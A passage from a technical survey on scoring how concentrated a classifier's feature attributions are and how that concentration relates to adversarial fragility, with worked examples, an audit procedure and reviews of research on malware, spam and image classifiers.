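The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. Here the top-1 share is 0.70 and the top-3 share is 0.90. The score is easy to understand, but someone has to choose k, and the score does not reflect how the rest of the attribution is distributed.

Melis and colleagues use two evenness scores, which are higher when the attribution is more even. One of them avoids the choice of k by using every top-k share. If F(k) is the top-k share and m is the number of features,

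E₁ = 2/(m − 1) × [m − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(m))]

In the example, the top-k shares are 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1. They add up to 4.35, so E₁ = 2/4 × (5 − 4.35) = 0.325. The score is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and 1 when the attribution is split equally among the features.

The other evenness score divides the total attribution by the largest:

E₂ = 1/m × total/largest = 1/5 × 1/0.70 = 0.286

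It also equals 1 when all shares are equal, but its minimum is 1/m. For a given number of features, it depends only on the largest share.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, define it for n shares sorted from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, cₙ:

G = 1 − 2 × Σ cₖ × (n − k + ½)/n

For the five shares, the sum is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.23, so G = 0.54. A higher Gini index means more concentration. The index equals (1 − E₁) × (n − 1)/n, which here is 0.675 × 0.8 = 0.54. The Gini index and E₁ always rank two lists of the same length by concentration in the same way, so their agreement is not extra evidence.

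Entropy treats the shares as if they were probabilities. For the example it is

0.70 × log₂(1/0.70) + 2 × 0.10 × log₂(1/0.10) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 1.457 bits

The effective number of features is 2 to the power of the entropy, or about 2.7, which means the attribution is as concentrated as if 2.7 features shared it equally. Some researchers instead divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives 1.9. Squaring makes small shares count for less, so this number is never higher than the one from entropy.

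The effective number also depends on how the shares are calculated. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) divides absolute attributions by their total, as above. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates entropy after a softmax, which raises e to the power of each attribution before dividing by the total. With its default setting, the five attributions in the example would have an effective number of 4.8. Expressing the same attributions in units a tenth the size, so that 0.70 becomes 7, would lower it to 1.06. Simple division gives 2.7 in both cases.

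Even when two lists have the same length, the scores can rank their concentration differently. The table compares the five shares with those of a detector that uses two of its five features equally and ignores the others.

| Score | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0, 0 | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 0.70 | 0.50 | One dominant feature |
| Top-2 share | 0.80 | 1 | Two equal features |
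| E₁ | 0.325 | 0.25 | Two equal features |
| E₂ | 0.286 | 0.40 | One dominant feature |
| Gini index | 0.54 | 0.60 | Two equal features |
| Effective number | 2.7 | 2 | Two equal features |
| Inverse-square number | 1.9 | 2 | One dominant feature |

Both answers are valid. The detector with a dominant feature can lose more of what it depends on if one feature fails, but the other detector can lose everything if two fail.

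### Adding irrelevant features

Malware detectors can have a million features, most of them irrelevant to any decision. Suppose the five shares belong to a detector with another 995 features that it ignores. The middle column of the table shows the scores if those 995 features have attributions of exactly zero. In the last column, the five attributions add up to 1 bit before each of the 1,000 features gets an extra 0.00072 bits. This is the upward bias from estimating mutual information by counting, given a yes/no feature, a two-class output and 1,000 inputs.

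| Score | Five features | 995 more, all zero | 995 more, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| E₁ | 0.325 | 0.0013 | 0.42 |
| E₂ | 0.286 | 0.0014 | 0.0025 |
| Gini index | 0.54 | 0.998 | 0.58 |
| Effective number | 2.7 | 2.7 | 63 |
| Inverse-square number | 1.9 | 1.9 | 5.7 |

Features with zero attribution don't affect the top-k share or either effective number, but they push the Gini index almost to 1 and both evenness scores almost to 0. A detector that relied equally on 50 of its 1,000 features would have a Gini index of 0.95. Estimation bias gives hundreds of the other features tiny shares, which together raise the effective number from 50 to 63. An auditor should therefore remove features that don't pass a shuffling test before calculating the effective number.

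Hurley and Rickard would consider the Gini index's response to the zeros correct. They compared fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met all of them. Under one criterion, adding zeros should increase concentration, as when people who own nothing join a population. Under another, duplicating the whole list should leave concentration unchanged. The entropy of the shares fails both, since adding zeros doesn't change it and duplicating the list doubles the effective number, here from 2.7 to 5.5.

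These criteria suit questions about proportions, but fragility depends on the number of features the classifier relies on. If an attacker can alter three features, the attack is no easier because the detector ignores a million others. If the duplicated features are independent, each has half its former share, so altering one achieves less. Hurley and Rickard call the duplication criterion arguable for some applications. The effective number and the top-k share therefore seem better for finding classifiers that depend too heavily on a few features.

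Researchers who use the Gini index can limit the problem by comparing models on the same inputs. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that most pixels in images of handwritten digits are black, so even an ordinary model has a high Gini index on these images. They therefore compare training methods by how much each raises the index above that of an ordinary model. Melis and colleagues calculate their evenness scores from 1,000 attributions per app, so m is the same for every classifier.

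### Where the attribution lies

All these scores depend only on the sizes of the shares, so none would change if play.google.com and the permission to send text messages swapped shares.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* shows how misleading this can be for images. It applied five measures of concentration to the maps that six attribution methods produced for six image classifiers. Which method gave the most concentrated maps depended on the measure. It was IDGI on five of the six classifiers by the Gini index, but the paper's own method, ERIG, on all six by entropy. The results for one classifier, a vision transformer, were as follows.

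| | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (higher is more concentrated) | 0.930 | 0.841 |
| Entropy as a fraction of its maximum (lower is more concentrated) | 0.921 | 0.823 |
| Overlap with the object | 0.7% | 12.0% |

IDGI puts much of its attribution on a few isolated pixels, which raises the Gini index, but the rest of its map varies a lot, which raises the entropy. The two measures may also disagree partly because the paper calculated them from differently processed versions of the maps.

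IDGI's maps overlapped least with the object on all six classifiers. The classifiers may have relied partly on the background, so low overlap doesn't prove that a map is wrong. But a map can have the same concentration score whether its attribution is on the object or on a few noisy pixels. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives a similar example for a satellite image containing forest, where a compact but misleading map had a Gini index of 0.47 and a more spread-out map had 0.08.

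An auditor who finds a high score should look up which features have the largest shares and check whether a second attribution method identifies the same ones.

### Whole datasets and single predictions

Concentration can describe a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset or its reasons for one prediction. The two can differ completely.

Suppose a detector recognises 100 equally common malware families, each by a string that occurs only in that family. Every detection depends on one string, so each has an effective number of 1. Over all malicious apps, each string has 1% of the attribution, so the effective number for the dataset is 100. Anyone who wants to hide a particular app has to alter only one string, even though the detector appears to use a wide range of evidence.

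Suppose a linear detector adds 1 for each of ten strings and flags an app only if all ten are present. Nine of the strings occur in every app in the dataset, and the tenth occurs in half of them. The tenth string has 1 bit of mutual information with the output, and the others have 0 because they never vary, so the effective number for the dataset is 1. But in any flagged app, each string contributes 1 to the score, so that prediction has an effective number of 10.

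Averaging the shares from many predictions can hide concentration but can't create it, because the entropy of the averaged shares is never lower than the average entropy of the individual predictions. Averaging raw attributions can create it, because a few predictions with very large attributions may dominate the average.

Melis and colleagues calculate evenness for each app and then average the scores, which avoids both problems but hides differences between apps. For one classifier with a curved decision boundary, E₁ was 0.46 on an app from the FakeInstaller malware family and 0.61 on one from the Plankton family. They also scored a linear classifier whose training limits the size of every weight. On the Plankton app, its E₁ was almost the same, at 0.63, but its E₂ was 0.53, compared with 0.26 for the curved classifier. The limit on the weights prevents any one attribution from becoming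 very large, which is what E₂ measures.

An auditor should report the spread of the per-prediction scores as well as their average. If 5% of predictions have an effective number below 2, for example, an attacker might look for those.

### How concentrated the label's dependence is

None of these scores has a natural cutoff. An effective number of 1 may be reasonable for a classifier that checks whether a temperature is above freezing. Whether concentration is excessive depends on the task, the alternatives and what could go wrong in use.

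The auditor can compare the output's effective number with the label's, calculated in the same way from the information that the features carry about the label. In the earlier example with two malware features, A and B each match the label in 90% of apps. Their Shapley shares of the information about the label are equal, so the label's effective number is 2. The trained classifier returns B. B's share of the information about the output is 0.84 bits and A's is 0.16, so the output's effective number is about 1.6, which means that the classifier's dependence is more concentrated than the label's. A's share is due only to its association with B. If the auditor measures use instead, the output's effective number is 1.

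*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) made this kind of comparison for language models that answer survey questions in the role of described people. It divided the predictable part of the answers among 31 attributes of those people, such as country and personal values.

| | Top-1 share | Top-3 share | Inverse-square number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people's answers | 36.2% | 60.0% | 5.97 |
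| Gemini's answers | 33.6% | 54.4% | 7.83 |
| GPT-5-mini's answers | 36.4% | 58.0% | 7.16 |

The models' answers were slightly less concentrated than real people's on most of these measures, so no single attribute drove the models' answers. But their answers depended more on personal values and less on country than real people's did. Similar concentration therefore doesn't mean that two sets of answers depend on the same features.

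This comparison also can't detect when a feature is only coincidentally related to the labels in the auditor's data. In the app collection of Arp and colleagues, the address play.google.com provided a lot of information about the label, so a detector's heavy dependence on it would seem justified.

### What equally accurate models rely on

Another comparison is with other models that are just as accurate. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as

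MR = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) / (expected loss with the feature intact)

Model reliance is a form of permutation importance written as a ratio of losses, where the loss can be the error rate. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling leaves the loss unchanged, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a chosen type whose loss is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model.

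For the two malware features, the classifier that returns B has an error rate of 10%, which rises to 50% when B is scrambled, so its reliance on B is 5. The classifier that returns A has the same error rate and a reliance on B of 1. No classifier that uses these two features can have an error rate below 10%, and among those that reach 10%, reliance on B ranges from 1 to 5. The trained classifier is at the top of that range, and a different one could avoid B without losing accuracy on this data.

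According to Fisher and colleagues, if even the lowest reliance in the range is high, the feature is essential to every accurate model of that type, and developers should give it careful attention. If even the highest is low, they can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy. In the first case, heavy dependence may be dangerous, but switching to another accurate model of the same type won't reduce it much.

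The range can also help an auditor study a model they can't run. Fisher and colleagues examined COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, by searching for models that predicted its published scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the main factors in COMPAS scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models they searched relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

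Finding the whole range is difficult. In 2018, Fisher and colleagues described it as an open problem for neural networks. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists later methods that find or approximate the sets of near-optimal decision trees, risk scores, models that add up a separate curve for each feature, and one type of neural network. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) searches across several types of model at once.

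A sample of good models may be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared feature rankings from the best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. On the bank dataset, agreement with the ranking from 10,000 trees was −0.22 for the best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), a pool of 1,000 near-optimal models on simulated data also revealed relevant features that the best model did not use.

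An auditor can retrain a neural network with different random seeds and settings and keep the accurate versions. If one of them relies much less on the feature, the dependence is avoidable. If none does, the search may still have missed a model that relies on it less.

### How many features could fail or change

The remaining comparison is with the conditions the classifier faces in use. An auditor who can estimate how many features could fail or be altered at once can use that number to choose k for the top-k share. For a hospital's classifier, k might be 1 because one laboratory test is sometimes missing. For an Android malware detector, Melis and colleagues note that attackers can safely add permissions or code that never runs, but removing features risks breaking the malware. An attacker might therefore be able to add dozens of features but not remove any.

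The top-k share should include only features that could change. In the five-feature example, if no attacker can alter the feature with a share of 0.70 and it never fails, the largest share at risk is 0.10. A string absent from an app usually has no attribution for that app, but an attacker may be able to add it, so the auditor has to examine the effect of additions separately.

Concentration is most clearly excessive when the features that could change have a large share and an equally accurate model relies on them much less. If no such model exists, the auditor may have to recommend protecting those features, collecting new ones or not using the classifier.

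### An audit procedure

1. Group features that share a source. Note which groups could fail or be altered in use, and how many at once. This number is k.

2. Collect inputs that resemble those the classifier will receive, and record the predicted class for each. If the classifier will face several kinds of input, keep them separate.

3. Estimate each group's Shapley share of the information about the output, and use a shuffling test to remove groups that score no better than chance. Keep any group that matters only in combination with others.

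4. Measure use by replacing each whole group with values from a random input and counting how often the decision changes. A group with a high information share but no effect here may be only associated with the output.

5. Calculate the top-k share and the effective number, for the whole dataset and for single predictions. Report how many groups there are and which have the largest shares.

6. Compare the results with the label's concentration, with other models of similar accuracy and with the changes expected in use. Set the limits before seeing the scores, so that they don't depend on the result.

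7. Replace the k most important groups that could change, all at once, and run the existing classifier again. This measures the combined effect on its decisions and accuracy, which the separate scores may not predict.

8. Retrain without those groups and compare the accuracy. *Which Site, and When* (2026), on predicting glacial floods and landslides, uses this test and concludes that if performance holds up, the original model wasn't really relying on the deleted features. That doesn't follow, because the new model may have learned to use others. If the existing classifier does badly in step 7 but the retrained one does well, the dependence was real and avoidable, and the retrained classifier is a candidate to replace it. The auditor should then repeat the procedure on the new classifier, which may depend just as heavily on something else.

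## Why concentrated reliance can make a classifier fragile

A classifier's fragility depends on the kind of change made to its input, so an auditor has to say which features can change, by how much, and whether an attacker or chance picks the change. A spammer who replaces three words in an email makes a sparse change, which alters a few features, possibly by a lot. Slightly blurring an image is a dense change, which alters almost every pixel by a little. Concentrated dependence makes a classifier more fragile to sparse changes but can make it less fragile to dense ones.

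### Changes to a linear score

The link is easiest to derive for a linear classifier such as Drebin, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to a constant b. If feature i, with weight wᵢ, changes by δᵢ, the score changes by wᵢ × δᵢ, whatever the other features are. To lower the score, an attacker decreases features with positive weights and increases features with negative weights, so only the size of each weight matters.

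- If the attacker can move k features by up to c each, the best choice is the k features with the largest weights. The score falls by c times the sum of the k largest weights.
- If the attacker can move every feature by up to ε, the score falls by ε times the sum of all the weights.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest weights divided by the sum of all the weights. It is the fraction of the possible damage that an attacker can still do when they can change only k features.

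The table shows how far the score can fall for a classifier with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and for one with weights (½, ½, ½, ½).

| Change | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature moves by 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two features move by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four features move by 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All four features move by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The concentrated classifier loses twice as much as the one that spreads its reliance across features when one feature moves a long way, but half as much when all four move slightly. It is no longer at a disadvantage once the attacker can move two features.

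Researchers also often limit the Euclidean length of a change, the square root of the sum of the squared movements. The largest fall is then this limit times the Euclidean length of the weights. The weights have length 1 in both classifiers, so concentration makes no difference under this limit.

Whether a fall in the score is enough to evade a classifier depends on where the score started. Suppose a typical malicious input has a value of 1 for the first feature and 0.2 for the others, and both classifiers flag inputs with scores above zero. The concentrated classifier gives this input a score of 1, so lowering the first feature by 1 is enough to evade it. The even classifier gives it 0.8 and still gives it 0.3 after the same change, so the attacker must also change a second feature. But lowering every feature by 0.4 evades the even classifier, while the concentrated one still flags the input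 unless the change reaches 1 per feature.

If all four features have a value of 1 instead, the even classifier starts at 2. It withstands the same dense changes as the concentrated classifier, and an attacker who can move features by 1 has to move all four. Spreading the weight therefore reduces robustness to dense changes only when the extra features are weaker than the first.

### Counting flips

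In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of changing one feature can depend on the values of the others. The three classifiers described earlier take only three bits, so we can check every case. The table shows how often flipping one bit changes the output, both when an attacker who knows the input picks the bit and when the bit is picked at random.

| Classifier | Best-chosen flip | Random flip |
|---|---|---|
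| Copy | 100% | 33% |
| Majority | 75% | 50% |
| Parity | 100% | 100% |

The attacker always flips the bit that the copy classifier returns, while a random flip hits that bit one time in three. A single flip cannot change the majority vote on two of the eight inputs, 000 and 111. On each of the other six, flipping either of the two bits that agree reverses the vote, so a random flip succeeds two-thirds of the time.

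The differences grow with the number of bits. With 101 bits, one flip can reverse a majority vote only if the split is 51 to 50.

| Classifier | Best-chosen flip | Random flip |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 100% | 1% |
| Majority | 16% | 8% |
| Parity | 100% | 100% |

The majority vote is far safer than the copy classifier against an attacker, but eight times as fragile against accidental errors. When the bits are independent and fair, no classifier that returns each class half of the time withstands a random flip better than copy does. A hospital worried about occasional random errors in its records could therefore prefer the copy classifier, while a company worried about spammers could prefer the majority vote.

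Equal weights also protect a classifier less when the features carry little information. If the 101 bits are fair coins, reversing the majority takes 4.5 well-chosen flips on average. If each bit independently matches the label 90% of the time, it takes about 41.

A classifier that depends equally on all its features can still be as fragile as possible. In parity, all bits have equal Shapley shares, yet flipping any one of them always reverses the decision. In a majority vote, a flip matters only when the other bits are almost tied, which becomes rarer as bits are added. Concentration scores can't distinguish parity from majority because they divide each attribution by the total. The QII scores before that division can, because on three bits they are twice as large for parity as for majority.

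### Training against missing features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, argued that a classifier shouldn't give too much weight to any single feature, however informative it seems in training. Their examples include a camera whose pixels die over time and a spam keyword such as "hurricane" that stops appearing. To avoid guessing which features would disappear, they treated training as a game. One player picks the weights, and the other deletes up to K features from each example, choosing those whose removal does the most harm.

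Deleting a feature sets it to zero, which removes that feature's weight times its value from the classifier's score. The opponent therefore deletes the K features that contribute most to the correct decision. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM), a standard way to train linear classifiers, penalises every training example that scores less than 1 on the correct side. Globerson and Roweis subtract the K largest contributions from the score before applying this penalty, so an example avoids the penalty only if it still scores at least 1 without those K features.

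In a simulation with 20 features, the first had a weight of 5 in the rule that generated the labels, and the others had weights of −2. As the first feature went missing from more of the test data, an ordinary SVM's error rose, while the error of their classifier, trained with K = 1, stayed roughly constant. Their method also lost less accuracy than the SVM when they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits.

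The digit test was easier than the game because the deletions were random. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using images with the same number of deletions as the test images, although in practice that number may be unknown. On a public spam dataset, their classifier beat the SVM even with no words deleted. They suggest that the SVM may have overfitted its 50 training emails or that the emails changed over time, so their classifier's advantage there isn't due only to resistance to deletion.

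### Making the weights more even

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading the weights as evenly as possible across features. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, describe the reasoning. Training gives the largest weights to the features that best separate the two classes, and a spammer can often guess which words these are. With more even weights, the spammer has to change more words. This may lower accuracy on unaltered emails, since the classifier no longer makes full use of its best features.

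One of Kolcz and Teo's methods trains several linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and averages their weights. Some subsets lack the strongest words, so the weaker ones get larger weights than they would otherwise. The average is still a single linear classifier, so it takes no longer to run.

Biggio and colleagues tested this method, and a similar one that trains each classifier on a random sample of the emails, with 20,000 training emails and 20,000 words. They measured evenness with E₁, the score based on all the top-k shares. Sampling emails raised E₁ from 0.309 to as much as 0.346 for logistic regression and from 0.233 to as much as 0.274 for an SVM. Accuracy on unaltered emails, which might have fallen, also rose slightly. When they simulated a spammer who knew all the weights, the classifiers with more even weights generally withstood more altered words.

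The SVM was the one exception. Averaging over random subsets of words never made it more robust, although its weights sometimes became slightly more even. The gains in evenness were small throughout, and every classifier eventually let all the spam through as the number of altered words increased.

The 2010 experiments also covered SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter that adds up weighted yes/no tests. Its developers adjust the weights by hand after training because they don't consider the learned weights reliable enough.

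### Limiting the largest weight

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) replaced the intuition behind even weighting with a derivation. It first scales the weights so that they add up to 1, then defines sensitivity as the fall in the score per changed feature. If K features change by at most 1 each, then

sensitivity ≤ average of the K largest weights ≤ largest weight

The largest possible sensitivity is 1 if one feature has all the weight and 1/d if d features share it equally. Limiting the largest weight therefore limits the damage per changed feature for any K.

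The paper's malware detector is an SVM like Drebin's, except that each weight must stay between a lower and an upper limit. The limits work because training still pushes each malicious app towards a score of at least 1. If no weight can exceed 0.1 and the constant b is zero, an app needs at least ten suspicious features to reach that score. Developers can also set different limits for different features, such as stricter ones for those that attackers can easily add. In tests, the detector withstood several times as many changed features as Drebin, but it used far more features, which takes more memory and makes its decisions harder to interpret.

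### Matching the weights to the attack

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* when even weights are the best choice. They apply a theorem about training an SVM to do well even if someone shifts the training examples in the most harmful way a fixed budget allows. Under mild conditions, this is equivalent to training on the original examples with an added penalty on the weights, and the way the budget measures a shift determines the penalty.

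| What the budget limits | Penalty on the weights | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| The total movement of all features | The largest weight | Even weights |
| The Euclidean length of the change | The Euclidean length of the weights | An ordinary SVM |
| The largest movement of any feature | The sum of the weights | Many weights of zero |

If an attacker can change the features by only a limited total amount, the most effective attack puts all of that change into the feature with the largest weight, so training has to keep that weight small. If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, the attacker can exploit every nonzero weight, so training removes the weights the classifier can do without.

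Demontis and colleagues tested five penalties on spam and on PDF files containing malware, using attacks that changed as few features as possible. As the theorem predicts, the classifier that penalised the largest weight was the most secure. They also proposed a mixture of the first and third penalties for phones and other devices, where a classifier with thousands of nonzero weights may be too slow. The resulting classifier was reasonably secure and used far fewer features.

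On the PDF files, this mixed classifier was more secure than an ordinary SVM, although its weights were less even as measured by E₂. As with Android malware, the attacker in this test could add keywords to a file but not remove them. E₂ depends on all the weights, including those the attacker could not exploit. An evenness score can therefore rank two classifiers wrongly if it ignores which changes the attacker can make.

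### Sparse weights as a defence

In the third row of the table, concentration protects the classifier, and some researchers have used it as a defence. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) adds a step that makes the input sparse before a linear classifier processes it. The paper shows, theoretically and in experiments on handwritten digits, that this protects against small changes to every pixel.

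Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, studied the weights themselves. They considered a linear classifier that is equally accurate on two equally common classes, and proved that its accuracy after the worst dense change can't exceed a limit proportional to

(gap between the classes' average scores) / (ε × sum of the weights)

Adding weight to a feature raises both the gap and the sum. If the feature hardly differs between the classes, the sum grows proportionally more than the gap and the limit falls, as in the four-feature example with three weak features. Sparse weights showed no such benefit for changes of limited Euclidean length. The limit then depends on how well the weights line up with the difference between the average inputs of the two classes.

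In deep networks, they found that moderate sparsity improved robustness against both dense and Euclidean changes, while too much sparsity reduced it. But they measured sparsity by counting connections and active units inside the network. A network can lose most of its connections and still use every pixel, so this result is weak evidence about concentration across input features.

### The feature-compression account

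Image and speech classifiers often withstand a lot of random noise, but a much smaller change designed by an attacker can fool them. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, attribute this to compression. They assume that a classifier reduces its N inputs to a far smaller number, M, of values and decides from those alone. For example, a typical classifier of handwritten digits reduces 784 pixels to 10 class scores.

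They expect compression because a good classifier has to ignore most of its input. A speech recogniser, for example, should return the same sentence whatever the speaker's pitch, accent or mood. The argument that compression leads to fragility is geometric.

1. If the M numbers are weighted sums of the inputs, only the part of a change that lies in M particular directions can affect them. The rest has no effect.

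2. A random change spreads over all N directions. Only about √(M/N) of its length lies in the M that matter, which is 11% for the digit classifier.

3. An attacker puts the whole change into those M directions, so a change about one-ninth as long can have the same effect.

Xie and colleagues prove that if a classifier relies only on M random weighted sums of its N input features, an attacker needs to change the input by at most about √(M/N) times the distance to the nearest input of another class. If the classifier relies on M other smooth functions of the input instead, they prove that the most harmful tiny change has at least √(N/M) times the average effect of a random change of the same length. *Trust but Verify* (2019), a longer version of the argument, calls fragility an unavoidable consequence of compression.

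Compression in this sense differs from concentration. The classifiers with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both reduce four inputs to one number, so M is 1 for both, and the worst change has at least twice the average effect of a random one. Spreading the weights evenly doesn't help here, because the theory limits the Euclidean length of a change.

Xie and colleagues also left the explanation untested. They tested a defence that converts a speech recogniser's transcript back into sound and compares the result with the original recording. The defence detected the attacks on all ten sentences they tried, but some unaltered recordings also matched poorly.

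*Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (Yi, Mudumbai and Xu, 2020) considers an attacker who alters a signal to reduce its mutual information with the label. It shows that this is much harder when several redundant copies of the signal are available. A classifier that discards redundant information loses this protection. However, the result concerns the information left in the signal, which a trained classifier may not be able to use.

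### Comparison with the best possible classifier

*Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include all four from the 2019 paper, instead compares how large a chosen change a neural network and an optimal classifier can each withstand. The paper points out that almost every classifier, including the best possible one, withstands larger random changes than chosen ones, so this gap alone can't explain why neural networks are so fragile.

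The simplest example has d training inputs, each made up of d random numbers and given its own label. Any two inputs are almost certainly at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that returns the label of the nearest training input withstands any change of up to about half that distance, or 71 when d = 10,000. A linear network that returns exactly 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others can be made to misclassify an input by a change whose size doesn't grow with d. Its robustness can therefore be as low as about 1/√d of the optimum, or 1% when d = 10,000.

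The network is fragile because each label's score must be 0 for every other training input, so the score can depend only on the part of the label's own input that no combination of the others can reproduce. An input has a length of about √d, but with d random inputs this part typically has a length of about 1. To change the predicted label, the attacker only has to cancel this part and add the corresponding part of another label's input.

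The "compressed feature" in such a network is a direction in the input space, which can involve every input, although Gao and colleagues describe the network as using a subset of the features. The direction in the example is random, so the weights are spread widely, and their effective number by the entropy measure is about three-quarters of d. An auditor who calculated this number would see no sign of concentration, even though the network is extremely fragile.

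The detailed theorems assume random data and mostly linear networks that fit their targets exactly. For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues give a more general argument. The optimal classifier responds to changes along the line from an input to the nearest input of another class, while the network responds most strongly to changes along its gradient. If θ is the angle between these two directions, and the gradient has a similar size everywhere, the largest perturbation the network can withstand is about cos θ times the largest the optimal classifier can.

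Their experiments support the theory best where its assumptions hold. They trained 50 linear networks with 12 inputs and kept the 18 that classified every training example correctly and had roughly the predicted weights. On average, these withstood 36% of the optimum, compared with a predicted 33%. For five images of the digit 7, cos θ was between 0.22 and 0.33, but the networks withstood between 25% and 82% of the assumed optimum. Allowing for changes in the gradient's size brought the prediction closer for all five images, but for one it was still 35%, compared with an actual 82%.

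An attack made the network classify four photographs of spaniels as Afghan hounds with changes of 6% to 8% of the assumed optimum. Gao and colleagues set that optimum at half the pixel distance to the closest hound photograph they could find. Photographs of different dogs also differ in background and pose, so a much smaller change might turn a spaniel into a convincing hound. If so, the true optimum may be much lower and the network's shortfall smaller. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the theory still needs to cover more general data, networks and training methods.

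### Rival explanations

Researchers disagree about why neural networks are fragile. Marzi and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that deep networks behave too much like linear classifiers, so tiny changes to many inputs add up. For example, if 784 pixels each have a weight of 1, increasing each by 0.01 raises the score by 7.84. On this view, networks are fragile because they respond to so many inputs, which is almost the opposite of depending on too few.

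Other explanations for fragility are that decision boundaries curve sharply or lie too close to the data. Another is that networks become fragile by learning patterns in the training data that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Gao and colleagues object that networks trained only on supposedly robust patterns were still fragile under stronger attacks. They add that a fragile pattern may be part of a robust one, in which case removing it from the data would be a mistake.

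*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) traces part of the fragility to the network's last layer, which usually computes a weighted sum of the network's internal features for each class. Wang replaced it with a layer that picks the class whose average internal features are closest to the input's. Neither network had trained on attacks, but when very small, dense changes were made to small photographs in ten classes, the usual network's accuracy collapsed while the modified one stayed accurate.

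Both networks compress the image before the last layer, so compression alone doesn't seem to determine how fragile a network is. The more robust layer also responds less to real differences between classes, which is a drawback. Wang notes that an earlier classifier based on the same kind of distance lost much of its accuracy on a dataset with 100 classes.

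## Experiments comparing concentrated attributions with robustness

If relying on a few features makes a classifier fragile to sparse changes, decisions with concentrated attributions should be easier to reverse by altering a few features. Researchers have compared concentration with robustness in malware detectors, image models and models of tabular data. These studies calculated attributions from gradients, from Shapley values or by hiding parts of the input, and none used mutual information.

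### Evenness and robustness in malware detectors

Melis and colleagues ran an early test in 2020 on two collections of Android apps. The first is called Drebin, which is also the name of the detector whose features all their classifiers used.

| Collection | Years | Harmless apps | Malicious apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2010–2012 | 121,329 | 5,615 |
| Tesseract | 2014–2016 | 116,993 | 12,735 |

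The malware in Tesseract is harder to recognise. Most of it set off 4 to 10 antivirus scanners, while most of the malware in Drebin set off 30 to 35.

They trained five classifiers on each collection. Four are linear: an ordinary SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression, and the SVM with limited weights described in the previous section. The fifth is an SVM with a curved decision boundary. They then ran the following test on each malicious app.

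1. Find the most harmful features to add, for several permitted numbers of additions. The simulated attacker knows the classifier but can't remove features.

2. Calculate the classifier's loss on each altered app, convert it to e^(−loss), and average the results. This robustness score is close to 1 if the classifier still confidently flags the app after the additions.

3. Calculate the app's attributions and their evenness.

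If the intuition is right, apps with more even attributions should have higher robustness scores. The table shows the correlations between evenness and robustness for 100 malicious apps, with attributions computed by integrated gradients and evenness measured by E₁, the score based on every top-k share.

| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
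| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| SVM with limited weights | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| SVM with curved boundary | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Melis and colleagues also tried Gradient*Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. For the linear classifiers in these experiments, it gives the same attributions as integrated gradients, so the agreement between the two methods is not extra evidence. On Drebin, the correlations for Gradient*Input ranged from 0.47 to 0.80, with the highest for the nonlinear SVM.

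The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. On Drebin, evenness measured with Gradient*Input therefore accounts for between 22% and 64% of the variation in robustness between apps. For ridge regression on Tesseract, it accounts for only 3%. Melis and colleagues write that all the Tesseract results for these two attribution methods had p-values below 0.01, meaning that chance would rarely produce them, but their table lists the p-value for the ridge result only as below 0.1.

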